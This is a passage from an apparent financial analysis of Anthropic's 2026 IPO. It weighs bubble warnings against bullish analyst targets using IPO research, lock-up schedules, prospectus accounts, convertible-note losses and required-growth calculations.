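He had been more cautious in July. He told Goldman's podcast that one huge IPO is not a wave, and gave the example of the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose enormous listing in 2019 was little guide to world markets. In a real wave, such as 1999 or 2021, roughly one company lists every working day. He also conceded that AI companies may sell shares because they need money for data centres, even if they don't think the shares are overpriced. This weakens the signal a good deal in Anthropic's case, because its computing commitments meant it would have wanted to raise money even at a price its managers thought too low.

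Lamont's evidence also counts against GMO's timing. The number of technology shares grew by 3 to 5% a year for several years in the 1990s, and prices kept rising. He therefore thinks heavy issuance is more a sign that a bubble is beginning than that it is ending. His view is closer to Ruggie's forecast than to Inker's.

Another of his signs is the first-day jump in the share price, which is usually 15 to 20% but grows much larger in a mania, averaging about 70% in 1999. Anthropic's jump was an ordinary 17%, so the "feeding frenzy" had not begun by November 19, at least among the investors who set the closing price.

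In June, Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that share issuance surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market (a fall of at least 20%) followed each time. However, this pattern is based on three well-known peaks. More American companies went public in 1996 than in 1999, but the market didn't peak until more than three years later. Ritter agrees that heavy issuance tends to precede low returns, but says that, like most such indicators, it works "about 52% of the time".

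*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, tests this more systematically. They searched American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a fall of 40% or more within the next two years as a crash.

Crashes followed in 21 of the 40 cases. Many of the other industries kept climbing, so the average return after a steep rise was unremarkable, and Fama was right that a steep rise alone is not a reason to sell. But the industries that later crashed tended to have more volatile prices, accelerating price rises and more companies issuing shares. Selling at the first warning was still expensive, because even in the cases that crashed, prices rose by roughly another 30% on average before the peak.

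This is the best evidence that share issuance helps to predict crashes, but it is hard to apply to Anthropic. The study measured how many of an industry's companies had increased their number of shares by at least 5% in a year, so SpaceX and Anthropic would count as two companies, however much money they raised. The result supports watching whether AI companies in general start issuing shares, as Lamont does, but it provides little evidence about the effect of two enormous sales. The sample of 40 cases is also small, especially since several come from the same dot-com boom.

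### What usually happens to people who buy after an IPO

Ritter's 1991 paper *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* followed 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. People who bought at the end of the first day and held for three years gained about 34% on average. Shares in companies of similar size in the same industries gained about 62%, so buyers of the new companies ended up with 17% less money. The gap was largest for young companies and for those that listed in the busiest years.

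Lamont compares IPOs to green bananas and, based on this kind of evidence, advises waiting one to three years before buying. He also thinks companies that have yet to make a profit tend to be more overpriced than others.

But Ritter included any company that had raised about $1 million or more, so many in his sample were tiny, and a simple average gives each of them the same weight as the largest. Companies with less than $100 million of yearly revenue have done worse than the market decade after decade, while larger ones have roughly matched it after their first day of trading. Among technology companies, he finds that profitability is not a very good guide to later returns, which contradicts Lamont on a point that matters for Anthropic.

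Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, far above Ritter's revenue threshold, so the usual argument against buying new shares does not apply to it. But most of the businesses in Ritter's group of larger companies have revenue of hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars. A company with $200 million of revenue can grow a hundredfold and still be smaller than many existing companies, whereas Anthropic would be worth more than the whole American stock market if its valuation grew that much.

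Size also matters to the supply argument because a large enough sale can affect other companies' share prices. If early investors in a $500 million company sell half of it, the buyers need $250 million, which is too little to have that effect. If Anthropic's owners sell half of the company, the buyers need hundreds of billions of dollars and will have to sell a lot of other shares to raise it. Studies of small companies can't measure this effect. But hundreds of professional investors study a company as large as Anthropic, so its price is less likely to depend on a few enthusiasts.

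### Lock-ups in the dot-com crash

The best-known study of lock-ups and bubbles is *DotCom Mania* (2003), by the economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson. They examined about 400 internet companies, whose shares rose more than tenfold in the two years to February 2000 and lost all those gains by the end of the year. They argue that, as in the example of the 100 buyers, optimists set the price while the float was small, and pessimists struggled to bet against the shares because they were hard and expensive to borrow. Then many lock-ups expired in the first half of 2000, and insiders who were less optimistic than the public could sell.

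The timing fits, but in the same months the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and some internet companies were visibly running out of cash. With one crash to study, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the lock-ups.

Evidence from ordinary times points to a much smaller effect. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001) studied 1,948 lock-up expiries between 1988 and 1997. Prices fell by an average of about 1.5% over three days, relative to their normal movement, while trading rose permanently by about 40%. A 1.5% fall is far smaller than a crash, though even that is odd, because everyone knows the date in advance and could sell beforehand.

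Facebook is a closer match for Anthropic in size, though its IPO in May 2012 valued it at only $104 billion. When its first lock-up expired that August, 271 million shares became eligible for sale and the price fell by 6% in a day. In November about 800 million more became eligible, and the price rose by more than 12%, apparently because investors had expected worse.

### Anthropic's lock-up schedule

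Anthropic's lock-ups are longer and more gradual than usual. Most companies bar insiders from selling for about 180 days, then lift the restriction on all their shares at once. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups and might let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO. It did both, although existing shareholders sold very little in the offering.

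MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the banks used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the sale to 1.127 billion. That is about 8.4% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding, or roughly 6% of the fully diluted count, which also includes options, staff awards and convertible securities. The table adds up the shares that holders may sell as the restrictions end.

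| When | Newly eligible shares | Running total | Part of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1.127 billion | 1.13 billion | 8% |
| First day of trading | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
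| Just after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

Further releases follow about every two weeks after each set of results, over roughly a year, until holders can sell everything. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that do not exist yet. Nearly 5.6 billion of the existing shares have no vote and belong mainly to business partners. Anthropic says in its prospectus that these generally become ordinary voting shares when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the partners can sell on the open market too.

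The 315 million shares available on the first day belonged to current and former staff, directors and officers other than the founders. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings. The public does not know how many shares they sold, and cannot work it out from the day's trading volume of 857 million shares, because the same share can be traded many times.

At the offer price, the shares released by February 2 are worth about $135 billion, which is more than the IPO raised. Those released after the annual results are worth another $141 billion. Spreading out the sales should prevent a very sharp fall on a single day but does not reduce the total. Inker made this point about SpaceX, which also staggered its lock-ups. He took the staggering as a sign that SpaceX's managers knew how big the shock would be.

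On November 10, nine days before trading began, Anthropic listed the earliest resale dates in a filing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported. So a careful fund would have allowed for them in the price it offered. The expiries should then have little effect on average, unless holders sell more than the market expects.

The release on December 15 is less than a quarter of the shares already eligible for sale, so investors would not learn much from a calm day. The release after the annual results is a better test of the supply argument, because it increases the number of eligible shares by more than 60% at once. By October 2027, the earliest end of Ruggie's strong period, holders will be free to sell most of Anthropic's shares. For his forecast to come true, demand from new buyers will have to keep exceeding sales by staff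 and early investors.

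## The prospectus as evidence of a bubble

Griffin and Ruggie had not seen Anthropic's accounts when they spoke about a bubble. Neither had McIntyre, who wrote on October 20 about the industry's collapse. Guests at the investor day had seen third-quarter revenue and an "adjusted" profit margin, but Anthropic did not publish its prospectus until October 26. Over the next few weeks, several critics argued that a bubble was already here, and most of them cited Anthropic's finances.

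Anthropic published the prospectus in stages, so the date of a remark still matters after October 26. The accounts in the first version ended in June, and Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the total for computing commitments was left blank. An amended version on November 2 added third-quarter accounts and listed the commitments as $895.4 billion. This is partly why critics quote different totals.

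### What Anthropic earned and lost

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, such as computing, salaries and research. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. The latest net loss below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and the other figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

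| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $80.7 billion loss for the half-year |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | (included above) |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $23.3 billion loss |

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026. Its operating loss in the 2026 period was $1.3 billion, or about 4% of revenue, so it was close to breaking even. Anyone who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation was paying almost entirely for future profits.

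Operating costs rose 66% in the third quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic said the main reasons were $5.0 billion spent on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches charitable donations.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. In the second quarter the figure was 8.4%. If that quarter had no similar charge, the profit margin barely changed even though quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion.

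A traditional software company would normally have had a higher margin, because selling another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Claude uses computing power for every answer, so Anthropic's costs grow with its sales. This margin is the strongest evidence in the income figures for the critics' case, but it covers only one quarter and may improve as cheaper long-term capacity replaces the short-term rentals.

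### How a $567 million loss became a $23.3 billion loss

Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a start-up whose shares are worth $10 each might borrow $10 million from an investor, who may later exchange the loan for 1 million shares. If the shares are worth $50 two years later, the right to 1 million of them is worth $50 million. The start-up then values the debt at $50 million instead of $10 million and books the $40 million increase as a loss.

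If the start-up also spent $1 million more than it earned over those two years, it reports a net loss of $41 million, though only $1 million has left its bank account. Once the investor exchanges the loan for shares, the debt disappears and the charges stop. If the shares fell from $50 to $30 before the exchange, the start-up would book a $20 million gain, even though its prospects had got worse.

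*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half to its notes. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, and other items made up the remaining amount of about $7.7 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also attributes most of that quarter's net loss to the notes. Anthropic's valuation had risen more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, which made the noteholders' right to exchange their loans for shares far more valuable.

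Amazon held most of the notes. The IPO has now turned them into shares, so the charge should largely end, as *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026) explained beforehand. Mowshowitz already considered them "de facto converted" in October. He also called Anthropic profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. That goes too far, because the company had an operating loss in those six months. Cash flow can be positive despite a loss, for example when customers pay in advance or the company pays its own bills late.

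The charge does reflect a real cost, but it fell on Anthropic's earlier owners. In the example, the start-up's other owners gave up shares worth $50 million for $10 million, and would have done better to wait and sell them at the higher price. Investors who bought in the IPO paid a price that already reflected Amazon's shares, as long as they used a share count that included those shares.

The losses on the notes can't be evidence that Anthropic is overpriced, because they measure how far its price rose. Someone who thinks the company is worth much less than $1 trillion should also think the notes were worth less and the true loss was smaller than reported.

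News reports often did not distinguish operating losses from net losses. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) described the operating result, which had gone from profit to loss. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) described the net result, since the previous quarter had no operating loss to continue.

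Tangermann (2026) made a more serious mistake in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, writing that Anthropic's expenses "still vastly outweigh" its revenue and citing a $42 billion loss for 2025. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had used up only about $10 billion of all the money it had ever raised, so its cash spending can't have exceeded its revenue by anything like $42 billion in one year. Most of that loss was probably another revaluation of the notes.

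The notes do give reason to worry about the wider AI sector. FAZ's *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet* links the striking entries in the prospectus to technology giants financing one another. Amazon lends Anthropic money and sells it computing, and when Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon books a gain. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic, none of which came from customer payments. Amazon's shares therefore look cheaper relative to its profits than they would without the AI boom, and part of those profits could reverse if AI valuations fell.

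### What "adjusted" profit leaves out

Companies often publish an adjusted profit, which leaves out costs that managers consider unusual or unimportant. There is no standard definition, and managers rarely make adjustments that reduce the profit. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter. That is a profit of about $1.9 billion, compared with the official loss of $567 million, so the adjustments added about $2.4 billion.

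The $2.0 billion donation charge probably accounts for most of the difference. The other $0.4 billion or so may be staff share awards, which technology companies usually exclude. Anthropic does not seem to have excluded the $5.0 billion cost of its expensive short-term computing. Excluding that alone would have produced a margin of 26%, so 11% is fairly conservative for an adjusted margin.

Leaving out the donations is reasonable for judging whether selling Claude is a good business, because Anthropic could end the programme without losing a customer. It is less reasonable for a shareholder if the programme continues, because whatever Anthropic gives to charity, in cash or shares, no longer belongs to its owners.

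Leaving out staff share awards is harder to justify. Anthropic competes for researchers who would demand far more cash if it stopped offering them shares, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Warren Buffett has made this objection since the 1990s, when technology companies treated share options as if they cost nothing.

The share awards may soon have a much larger effect on Anthropic's accounts. Many private companies make awards that staff can keep only if the company lists. They book no cost for these awards until the listing, then book several years' worth at once. Facebook booked more than $1 billion of these costs in the quarter of its IPO in 2012 and reported a loss as a result. If Anthropic's awards work the same way, its accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will contain a very large charge that its adjusted profit omits. Investors could fairly ignore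 the part of the charge that relates to earlier years, but they should count the cost of a normal year's awards.

Some of Anthropic's supporters may want to go further and exclude the extra cost of renting computers at short notice. If these cost twice as much as capacity under a long contract, better planning would have saved Anthropic $2.5 billion in the third quarter and given it an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. But a company that can't predict its own growth is likely to face similar costs again. Ordering more capacity in advance could avoid them, but would add to the commitments that worry the critics.

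### Michael Burry's warnings

Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, was the best-known investor to take an outright negative view. In June, long before the prospectus was public, he said that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was worth even $1 trillion, according to NDTV.

At the end of September he went further and hoped for a market crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing, "for the benefit of humanity", according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). He wanted this because he thought the share sales would drain and destroy trillions of dollars, and he regarded even that as the least of the harm the companies would do, according to GRYOnline.pl's *Inwestor z „Big Short” kibicuje krachowi AI*.

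His October remarks do rest on the prospectus, though the fullest version of them is second-hand. On October 28 a social media account that follows Burry posted that he thought the filing showed the AI boom to be "catastrophically vulnerable". Mark (2026), in *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth!*, reproduced the post, which lists four reasons:

- Anthropic owed $537 billion for computing, and pending deals could take this to $800 billion.
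- It brought in about $65 billion a year, so it owed about 12 times its revenue.
- Half of the $537 billion was due to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- Quarterly sales growth had slowed from 144% to 46%, while computing costs had risen 78%.

The figure of 12 times revenue is misleading because it compares many years of bills with one year of sales. It also uses the $800 billion total, which includes the pending deals. Spread over ten years, that total is $80 billion a year, or about 1.2 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is still a lot for a company with other costs.

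Burry's comparison between sales and computing costs also looks wrong. The accounts that were public on October 28 ended in June, so the 78% rise in computing costs probably belongs to the second quarter, when revenue rose 144%. The amended accounts later gave his point some support, because total costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter, but they did so only because of the donation charge.

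The money due to Amazon, Google and Microsoft fits Burry's conclusion best. If Anthropic could not pay, these suppliers would lose revenue that they had counted on when they built data centres. According to the post, Burry thinks this arrangement works as long as AI keeps growing but could collapse after one slowdown. He is arguing that the boom is fragile, which is different from arguing that Anthropic's shares cost too much, because even a very risky share can be cheap.

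Burry also has a financial interest. wallstreetONLINE's *Burry wünscht sich den Crash* (2026) reports that a fund he advises is betting on a crash in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. His record since 2008 is mixed. In January 2023 he posted "Sell" on Twitter, and two months later, after share prices had risen, he admitted he had been wrong.

### How much Anthropic would have to sell

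On October 30, the economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings argued that Anthropic "still looks bubbly" after reading the first version of its prospectus. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) calculates how much revenue the company would need in 2031 to justify its price.

They assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year. A company worth $2 trillion today would have to be worth about $3.2 trillion in five years. Large American technology companies trade at about 21.3 times their yearly profit, so Anthropic would need a yearly profit of about $151 billion. They also assumed an operating margin of 30%, which leaves 23.7% of revenue as profit after tax.

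The published answer is revenue of $519 billion a year, but those assumptions give about $640 billion for a $2 trillion company. The published figure fits a starting valuation of about $1.6 trillion. The mistake doesn't help Anthropic much, because at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion the same method still gives about $480 billion. That is more than Google's current revenue and about seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 48% a year for five years to reach it.

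The revenue Anthropic would need to justify its price depends heavily on its operating margin. It would need about $360 billion at a margin of 40% and about $720 billion at 20%. At 8.4%, the margin in its best quarter so far, it would need $1.7 trillion, more than twice what any company has ever sold in a year. To justify the price, Anthropic would therefore need both much more revenue and a much better margin.

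Two other assumptions affect the required revenue in opposite ways. A company still growing quickly in 2031 would probably trade at more than 21.3 times its profit, so Anthropic could justify the price with less revenue. But Anthropic will issue new shares to staff and perhaps to investors, so its total value has to rise by more than 10% a year for each existing share to gain 10%.

Bernstein and Cummings took Anthropic's starting revenue and commitments from the prospectus, but their target is so high because of the price and their own assumptions, so they could have made nearly the same calculation in September. They acknowledge that it is highly speculative, as I would expect of any estimate of revenue five years ahead for a company that grew thirteenfold in a year.

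Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, showed how little the prospectus can settle. The firm estimated a buyer's yearly return over ten years at a $2 trillion valuation, under two assumptions about next year's revenue:

- If the third-quarter slowdown continues, next year's revenue is about $82 billion and the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the 5% or so available on American government bonds.
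- If revenue grows at the slowest of eight rates that the firm measured from the filing, it reaches about $193 billion and the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

Both cases assume that revenue later grows as fast as it did at Alphabet, Google's parent, in its best decade. Someone who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would earn almost 3 percentage points a year more, which lifts the slow case to between 5% and 8%, still a poor return for so much risk. People who bought at the first trade did so at a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, so the lower returns apply to them. Six quarters of accounts aren't enough to tell which of these two years is coming, and Cape Fear Advisors didn't claim to know.

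### Critics who argued from other evidence

The economist Dean Baker warned of an American housing bubble in 2002, about four years before prices peaked. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, published on November 12, ten days after the amended accounts became public, Baker (2026) criticized valuing Anthropic by its revenue. He objected to a *Financial Times* calculator that multiplies expected revenue by a price-to-sales multiple. He noted that if Anthropic had $300 billion of revenue and $300 billion of costs, a multiple of five would value it at $1.5 trillion even though it made no profit.

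He is right about the method, because a price-to-sales multiple always assumes something about profit. For example, a multiple of about five makes sense for a company that keeps 23.7% of its revenue as profit and trades at 21.3 times that profit. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about 22 times its annualised revenue, which requires enormous growth as well as profit.

But Baker's $300 billion of yearly costs is an assumption, not a figure from the accounts. He also wrote that Anthropic owes several hundred billion dollars a year in computing fees, though the payments due by the end of 2030 average a little over $100 billion a year. His example shows that the calculator can give absurd answers, but it is little help in judging whether $1.5 trillion is one of them.

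Matt Scherer, co-author of an October report on protecting the public from an AI crash, used the amended prospectus on the day it appeared. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) cited at least $582 billion of commitments that Anthropic can't cancel, and argued that these are debts in practice although they are not on the balance sheet. He also wrote that revenue growth had "slowed to a crawl". Growth had slowed, but this is a large exaggeration, because growth of 47% in a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold if it continued for a year.

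Scherer called the 2026 results unreliable because nobody had audited them. Quarterly accounts are normally unaudited, even at long-established public companies, and the SEC requires audits only for full years. But buyers have less protection than usual in this case, because Anthropic earned most of its lifetime revenue in 2026 and the audited results for that year will arrive only after the IPO.

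*Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Gary Gensler, who ran the SEC under President Biden, told CNN in the week of the IPO, "It's already a bubble." He based this on AI infrastructure spending, which some estimates put at up to $800 billion a year, and on a historical pattern in which heavy investment in a new technology levels off and then shrinks, rather than on the prospectus. His argument is close to Griffin's and has the same weakness, since he said he could not tell when the downturn would come or how bad it would be.

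### Which risk factors mean anything

The prospectus has 94 pages of risk factors, and journalists quoted many of them. Buyers can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out an important risk, while an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm, so lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of. A warning is evidence of overpricing only if an overpriced company would be more likely than a fairly priced one to include it, which is not true of most warnings.

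Companies that warned of losses in their prospectuses have had very different outcomes. Amazon told investors in its 1997 prospectus that it expected substantial losses for the foreseeable future, and people who bought those shares and kept them made very large gains. Pets.com also warned of continuing losses, and it closed within a year of listing.

*Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) highlighted Anthropic's statement that some of its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Founders often write similar statements when they list a company. Google's founders told investors in 2004 to expect some bets that looked speculative or even strange. Anthropic's statement is mostly evidence that its managers knew how $895 billion would look, and it doesn't show whether they were right to commit the money.

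TechRadar put the most quoted warning in its headline, *Anthropic says AI may 'pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity'*. Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) also reported the chief executive's warnings alongside the share sale. Hardly any other company would include the warning TechRadar quoted, so it is not boilerplate. But it is a poor guide to the share price, because a technology that powerful might earn its owners a great deal of money, or governments might restrict it before it does.

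A few warnings are specific enough to affect an estimate of future profits. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic added that it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy, which it defines as AI dramatically speeding up progress. Rijo writes that this could trigger extra safety rules. Those rules might delay Anthropic's new models or make them more expensive, while rivals with looser rules carried on.

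Mowshowitz picked out another passage from the first version of the prospectus. Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop", that is, to have its AI do the research that produces better AI, and as he reads it, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This supports the critics' case better than the $80.7 billion loss does, because anyone who buys shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation needs Anthropic to stay ahead for many years, and its managers have tied that to a research goal they have not yet reached.

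## The case that the price was justified

The best evidence against the warnings is Anthropic's revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, more than 12 times as many as a year before. A handful of buyers could not have produced growth that broad. Sales are still fairly concentrated, though, as Damodaran (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, with the five largest customers accounting for 25% of revenue.

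Supplying Claude to customers is also very profitable, excluding the cost of developing it. *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) reports the investor Tomasz Tunguz's figure of 85% for Anthropic's gross margin, so serving customers cost $15 out of every $100 of sales. Training new models and other research took most of the rest.

Optimists expect computing costs to shrink relative to sales, because Anthropic can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers. According to Damodaran, these costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, then rose to about 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic rented a large amount of capacity at short notice.

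Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI told Shao that it can be rational to pay extra for computing to reach a new capability before rivals. He is probably right, but every rival can reason the same way. The optimists can be right about profits only if Anthropic stays ahead without spending most of its revenue to do so.

### Analysts who called the shares cheap

A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually in about a year. A fair value is an estimate of what the share is worth today. The valuations below assume about 18.5 billion shares, the fully diluted count implied by Morningstar's figures.

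| Firm | Published in 2026 | Target or fair value | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | November 11 | $92 (fair value) | $1.7 trillion |
| Moneybase | November 16 | $86.28 (fair value) | $1.6 trillion |
| KGI | November 16 | $100 | $1.9 trillion |
| New Street | November 17 | $105 | $1.9 trillion |
| Needham | November 19 | $150 | $2.8 trillion |
| Wedbush | November 23 | $120 | $2.2 trillion |
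| Canaccord | November 24 | $135 | $2.5 trillion |
| Baird | Week of November 30 | About $124 | $2.3 trillion |

Scott Berg of Needham was the most enthusiastic. On November 24 the shares closed at $81.92, just below the offer price, and he said that anyone who bought at that price would come to see it as "a steal" (Chittum (2026), *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'*). A week later the shares were trading at around $110. Even then, Baird's Rob Oliver thought the mood about AI was "too bearish", according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). But his target was only 13% higher, not much more than the return a buyer might want for holding such a risky share for a year.

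Most of these analysts think Anthropic will compete for companies' spending on wages as well as their software budgets. 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026) reports Needham's estimate that the AI market could reach $5.6 trillion a year, or 10% of a $56 trillion global labour market. David Hynes of Canaccord sees this change beginning in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its users started by asking questions and now hand over whole tasks, which takes more computing and is worth more to them. 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026) adds that he considers the computing commitments and the durability of Anthropic's lead major risks.

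Pierre Ferragu of New Street based his forecast on cloud computing, which accounted for 30% of the growth in companies' technology spending between 2010 and 2025. 东方财富网's *Anthropic尚未上市便获“买入”评级 机构目标价最高达105美元* (2026) reports that he expects AI to account for nearly 25% of the growth in spending on knowledge work by 2040. That market is ten times larger than technology spending, and he thinks AI is spreading through it twice as fast as cloud computing spread.

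The weak point in all these arguments is the step from the value of the work to the seller's revenue. If AI does a $50,000 job for $2,000, the market for that job has shrunk by 96%, and how much of the $48,000 saving the seller can keep depends on competition. Morningstar's analyst, Khan (2026), addresses this most directly in *Chasing New Frontiers*. He argues that companies have paid extra for the best software for more than two decades and will do the same for the best models. He gives Anthropic a "narrow" moat because he expects its research skill and long-term computing contracts to keep its returns high for ten years.

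None of the eight firms in the table helped to sell the shares. Anthropic (2026) listed all 22 banks that did. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the sale and earned $113 million each, according to Chittum (2026). Banks that sell an IPO customarily wait about 25 days before their analysts publish opinions, so the November ratings came almost entirely from firms that had no part in the sale.

But outside analysts also have reasons to be generous. They want access to a company's managers, and their employers may hope to work on its next share sale. MarketWatch reported at least 12 "buy" ratings, three neutral ones and no "sell" ratings. The lack of "sell" ratings means very little, because only about 5% of ratings on large American companies are "sell". At that rate, a group of 15 analysts would give no "sell" ratings almost half the time.

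Goldman is an interested party, but its forecast of revenue growth is close to Needham's. Goldman expects revenue of about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027, a rise of 161%, while Needham expects a rise of 156%.

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so Goldman's forecast for the full year leaves about $19 billion for the fourth quarter, only 11% more than in the third. Revenue would then have to grow by about 25% in every quarter of 2027 to reach $136 billion for that year. Goldman may have set a cautious figure for the fourth quarter. Otherwise, it was forecasting a sharp slowdown followed by a recovery, which is harder to believe than steady growth.

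Anthropic's growth over the past year is a reason to be wary of arguments that assume its sales will soon slow. Several critics of the IPO extrapolated from one slower quarter, which is too little evidence of a lasting trend.

The growth is weaker evidence that the shares were cheap, because the funds that paid $83 in November already knew about it. That price valued the company at about eight times its September 2025 valuation. The shares were cheap only if those funds still expected too little of the company.

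### Two ways to count sales

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times that figure, and $2 trillion is about 29 times. The analysts in Shao's article used revenue over the past four quarters, $35.3 billion, and got multiples of 43 to 57 for the same valuations. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because Anthropic's revenue was much lower at the start of those four quarters.

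Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, told Shao that only 14 of 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 were priced above 40 times the past year's sales, and that those 14 returned less than the market on average. For Anthropic, 40 times sales is about $1.41 trillion, so a $1.5 trillion valuation would be slightly above that threshold.

The comparison, however, depends on which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion figure uses the fully diluted count. At $83, the 13.4 billion existing shares were worth $1.1 trillion, or about 31 times sales. Fourteen companies are also too few to support much of a conclusion about Anthropic, whose revenue rose twelvefold in a year, making the past year's sales a poor guide to its size.

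Multiples like these are useful for comparing similar companies, but few companies are similar to Anthropic. A more informative question is how large the business would have to become to justify the price.

### How fast Anthropic would have to grow

The following simplified calculation is this report's own. Suppose an investor buys at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, without dividends.

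1. Growing at 10% a year for ten years multiplies $1.5 trillion by 2.59, so the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion in 2036.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, as they might for a large and still growing company, the profit has to be about $156 billion.
3. If the company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, its revenue has to be about $520 billion.
4. Going from $68 billion to $520 billion in ten years takes growth of about 23% a year.

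The table repeats this for a valuation of $2 trillion and for other profit margins.

| Valuation at purchase | Profit margin after tax | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 40% | $390 billion | 19% |
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | $520 billion | 23% |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | $780 billion | 28% |
| $2 trillion | 40% | $520 billion | 23% |
| $2 trillion | 30% | $690 billion | 26% |
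| $2 trillion | 20% | $1,040 billion | 31% |

If Anthropic issues 2% more shares to its staff every year, the company's value has to grow by about 12% a year for each share to gain 10%. At a 30% margin, this raises the required revenue growth from 23% to 25% for a buyer at $1.5 trillion, and from 26% to 29% for a buyer at $2 trillion. Selling new shares for cash at a fair price hurts existing owners less, because they own part of the company that receives the cash.

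Bernstein and Cummings calculated a much higher required growth rate, 48% a year, mainly because they used a period of five years instead of ten. They assumed that by 2031 investors would value Anthropic like any other large technology company. The ten-year calculation assumes the shares can stay expensive until 2036, which is reasonable only if Anthropic is still growing quickly in the early 2030s.

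If revenue reached $136 billion in 2027, as Goldman forecasts, a buyer at a $1.5 trillion valuation would need it to grow by only about 16% a year after that.

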